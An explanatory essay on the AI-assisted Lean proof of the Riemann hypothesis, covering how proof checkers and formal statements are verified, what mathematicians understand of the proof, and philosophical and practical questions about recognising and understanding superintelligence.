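Lean checks proofs with a small piece of code called the *kernel*, which accepts a step only if it follows from the axioms and earlier steps. The check is the same whether a person, an AI or a random number generator produced the proof.

The kernel could have a bug, and Lean had one in 2026 that could in principle have let a false proof through. Programmers have therefore written several kernels in different languages. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that two of them are unlikely to share the same mistake. Alpöge's proof passed several of these kernels. Two of the checkers come with proofs that they can't accept a false proof, provided ordinary set theory is sound. The tests ran on an exported copy of the proof, so hidden code in the original files could not have tampered with the tests.

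Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, also confirmed that the theorems rely only on Lean's three standard axioms. This check matters because anyone can prove any statement in Lean by adding it as an axiom.

None of these programs can check whether the formal statement means what people think it means. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, illustrates this with a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem. Under the theorem, aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers a, b and c and any n of 3 or more. The two-line version uses natural numbers, which include 0 in Lean, so it is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

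Nobody could prove that false version, so people would soon notice the mistake. A mistake that makes a statement too weak is more dangerous. Suppose the two lines had excluded 0 but covered only values of n that are multiples of 4. Fermat proved that case in the 17th century, so Lean would have accepted a proof.

A practical problem for AI mathematics is that the statement checked in Lean can differ from the paper's claim. About 290 of the papers OpenAI released in October came with Lean code, and in around 38 of them the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to settle a question in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its code proves only one of the paper's corollaries. OpenAI never claimed that the code proved more than that, but a reader who saw "checked in Lean" could easily have assumed it did.

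Checking the statement sometimes takes a lot of work. In another recent project, an AI company produced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem with one of the longest proofs in mathematics. A person would have to read about 5,600 lines of definitions to be sure that the code states the right theorem. The Xena post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the most intricate definitions, and thought the best evidence that the statement was correct was that the proof worked.

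The Riemann hypothesis was an unusually easy case to check. In *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, Loeffler and Stoll (2025) wrote a formal statement of it for Mathlib well before anyone had a proof. The statement is a few lines long, and experts in both Lean and number theory had examined it. Two separate programs then confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was exactly that statement. If a superintelligence worked on a question it had thought of itself, people would have no such statement to compare with its theorem.

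### What mathematicians understand so far

Mathematicians can already outline the proof. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides it into one very hard estimate and two fairly standard steps. The estimate shows that a certain sum over primes stays below roughly √x throughout some very long stretches of numbers. If the zeta function had a nontrivial zero to the right of the line where Riemann conjectured they all lie, the sum would exceed that bound somewhere in those stretches. A symmetry of the function then rules out nontrivial zeros to the left of the line.

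The main idea behind the estimate also seems possible to explain. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* describes it as a conflict between divisibility and size. A whole number divisible by a billion must be either zero or at least a billion, so showing that it is smaller than a billion shows that it is zero. The proof builds much more complicated objects with the same kind of conflict.

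International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that James Maynard, a Fields Medalist at Oxford, called it "slightly unsatisfying" that the proof came from AI and noted that no human yet fully understood it. Several people are trying to turn the code into ordinary mathematics, with a lot of help from AI.

| Text | Length | State in early December 2026 |
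|---|---|---|
| Original Lean proof | 17 million lines | Confirmed |
| Readable Lean version | About 300,000 lines | Confirmed |
| Compact Lean version | About 76,000 lines | Confirmed |
| Rubinstein's guide | 265 pages | Unfinished, and relies on 13 statements it doesn't prove |
| Bartosz Naskręcki's account | 1,155 pages | No full independent review by people |
| The rh-lean-roadmap project's account | 1,687 pages | No full independent review by people |

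De Toffoli and Duede (2026), in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that a real proof must be something people can share, understand and gain insight from. By that standard, Alpöge released a certificate that the Riemann hypothesis is true, but not yet a proof. This is partly a dispute about the word "proof", since their argument doesn't cast doubt on the theorem. But they are right that mathematicians wanted more than confirmation, because most of them already believed the hypothesis and hoped a proof would explain why it is true.

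Well before 2026, mathematicians relied on proofs that no single person understood. In Vice's *Number Theorist Fears All Published Math Is Wrong*, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London said he believed that "no human, alive or dead" knew every detail of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. People had written every part of that proof, and each author presumably understood their own, but some parts of the Riemann proof were new to everyone, including the man who announced it.

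It is too early to tell how much people can learn from the proof. The mathematician Terence Tao said in March that the problem would need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, Zador thinks the proof needed no new kind of mathematics, and compares Claude's approach to Deep Blue's search through chess moves. He bases this on an automatic analysis of the text and code, and warns that he is not a mathematician. Root.cz reports that the proof contains a surprising link between the primes and elliptic curves, which sounds more like the new connection Tao described.

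### Could there be thoughts that people can't have?

Given enough time, people may come to understand the whole Riemann proof. Philosophers disagree about whether people could eventually understand everything a superintelligence could think.

The physicist David Deutsch argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that people are *universal explainers*, able in principle to understand anything that has an explanation. Part of his argument comes from computing. A pocket calculator can do only a few things, but a machine that passes a fairly low threshold can run any program, given enough time and memory. A person with a pencil and unlimited paper could do the same. A superintelligence would be running some program, so people could in principle work through it, and the machine could surpass them only in speed and memory.

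A person can carry out a program without understanding it, as the man in Searle's Chinese room does. Someone who checked all 17 million lines by hand would confirm the Riemann hypothesis but might have no idea why it is true. Deutsch also argues, without relying on computing, that calling part of the world permanently beyond human explanation is much like believing in the supernatural. His argument is a good reason to keep trying to understand, but it doesn't show that every attempt will succeed.

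In a 1989 paper, the philosopher Colin McGinn called a mind *cognitively closed* to something if its ways of forming concepts can never lead it to grasp that thing. A monkey can grasp things that a rat can't, and people can grasp things that a monkey can't, such as electrons. McGinn saw no reason why other minds couldn't grasp things that people can't, and thought that people might be closed to the link between brain and consciousness. Bostrom's concept of quality superintelligence relies on a similar comparison, in which a superintelligence is to people as people are to chimpanzees.

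Deutsch answers the comparison by arguing that people passed the threshold and monkeys never did. Similarly, a calculator can't run a chess program, while an old laptop can run anything a new one can, only more slowly. People can also extend their own concepts. Nobody can picture a four-dimensional cube, but a student with the right notation can work out that it has 16 corners and 32 edges.

McGinn's side can point to quantum mechanics. Physicists have calculated with it successfully for a century but still disagree about what it means. That question could be closed to human minds or just hard, and people can't tell which, because every question anyone has answered looked the same beforehand.

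The Riemann proof doesn't support McGinn's view, because every line of it follows from definitions and rules that people wrote. But a proof that people could understand in principle can still be too long for anyone to read. A proof a hundred times as long as the original would take about eight hundred years to read, even if a good student could follow any single line.

The compact version is more than 200 times shorter than the original. Reading it at the same speed would take about two weeks, although its lines are probably harder to follow. But Kurt Gödel pointed out in 1936 that, for any fixed set of axioms, even the shortest proofs of some short statements are extremely long. Stronger axioms can shorten some of these proofs, if people are willing to trust those axioms.

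Deutsch could therefore be right even if people kept falling further behind. If a superintelligence produced one result a day and experts needed two weeks to absorb each one, after a year they would have understood about 26 of the 365 results. Experts could divide up the reading, as scientists do now, but then most of them would take most results on trust.

People can also use ideas they only partly understand. Zenil and colleagues give the example of Magnus Carlsen, the former world chess champion, who changed his style after studying AlphaZero's games and began, for instance, to push the pawns at the edge of the board more aggressively. In their view, he learned what the program was aiming for without reconstructing its reasons. They expect scientists to trust AI's methods in the same way, because they work. Such trust is fairly safe in chess, where a bad idea soon loses games.

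### How would anyone recognise a superintelligence?

Examiners usually know more than the people they examine, but human examiners would not know more than a superintelligence. Genewein and colleagues call this the *evaluation problem*. METR already has trouble building tests that are hard enough for current models. If models become capable enough, people might not be able to write the questions or mark the answers.

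In 2016, on move 37 of a game against the champion Lee Sedol, the Go program AlphaGo played a stone where no strong player normally would. Some expert commentators thought it was a mistake but changed their minds as the game went on, and AlphaGo won. In *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, Yates (2026) suggests that the Riemann proof might be the equivalent moment for mathematics. The result of the game settled the matter in Go, and the proof checker settled it in mathematics, so neither case depended on human judgement. In a field without such a check, people might keep mistaking a superhuman decision for an error.

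People can learn a great deal about a system far more capable than they are by giving it problems that are hard to solve but easy to check. But such problems leave out most other kinds of work. *Understanding AI* raises the possibility that a model could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. Superintelligence requires a large advantage in virtually all domains, so even a perfect record on checkable problems would not show that a system is superintelligent.

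For the rest, people could compare results over time. A government could give a machine and several of the best human teams the same budget to reduce road deaths in similar regions, then count the deaths after five years. Nobody would have to understand the machine's methods. But each trial would be slow and cover only one task, and the machine might have changed completely by the end.

Edward Hughes, Michael Dennis and colleagues at Google DeepMind suggested another sign in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (2024). They call a system *open-ended* if an observer finds its output both novel and learnable. The observer tries to predict later outputs from earlier ones. The output is *novel* if, whatever the observer has seen so far, outputs further ahead keep getting harder to predict. It is *learnable* if seeing more of the output makes the predictions better.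 In this invented example, the error rises from left to right and falls from top to bottom, as the definition requires:

| Outputs seen so far | Error on the 20th | Error on the 40th | Error on the 60th |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| 15 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 |

A clock fails the test because its output never gets harder to predict, and random noise fails because studying it doesn't make it easier to predict. Whether a system passes also depends on who is observing it. Hughes and colleagues imagine a system that designs aircraft. It would be open-ended for an engineering student, who would keep learning from the designs, but not for a mouse, which would learn nothing from them.

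AlphaGo meets the definition of open-endedness for human Go players, who were surprised by its moves and improved by studying them. The definition is too broad to be a test for superintelligence by itself, because a good enough library would also keep surprising and teaching a reader for a lifetime. Hughes and colleagues avoid this problem by treating open-endedness as necessary but not sufficient for superhuman intelligence.

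It may also leave out some superintelligent systems. If McGinn is right, some of a superintelligence's work could be as incomprehensible to us as the aircraft are to the mouse, and the system would not count as open-ended for any human observer. People might still be able to confirm that its methods worked. If a machine could factor any 2,000-digit number within a minute by a method nobody could understand, anyone could check its answers by multiplying. After a million checks, they might know no more about its method than Cole's audience knew about his.
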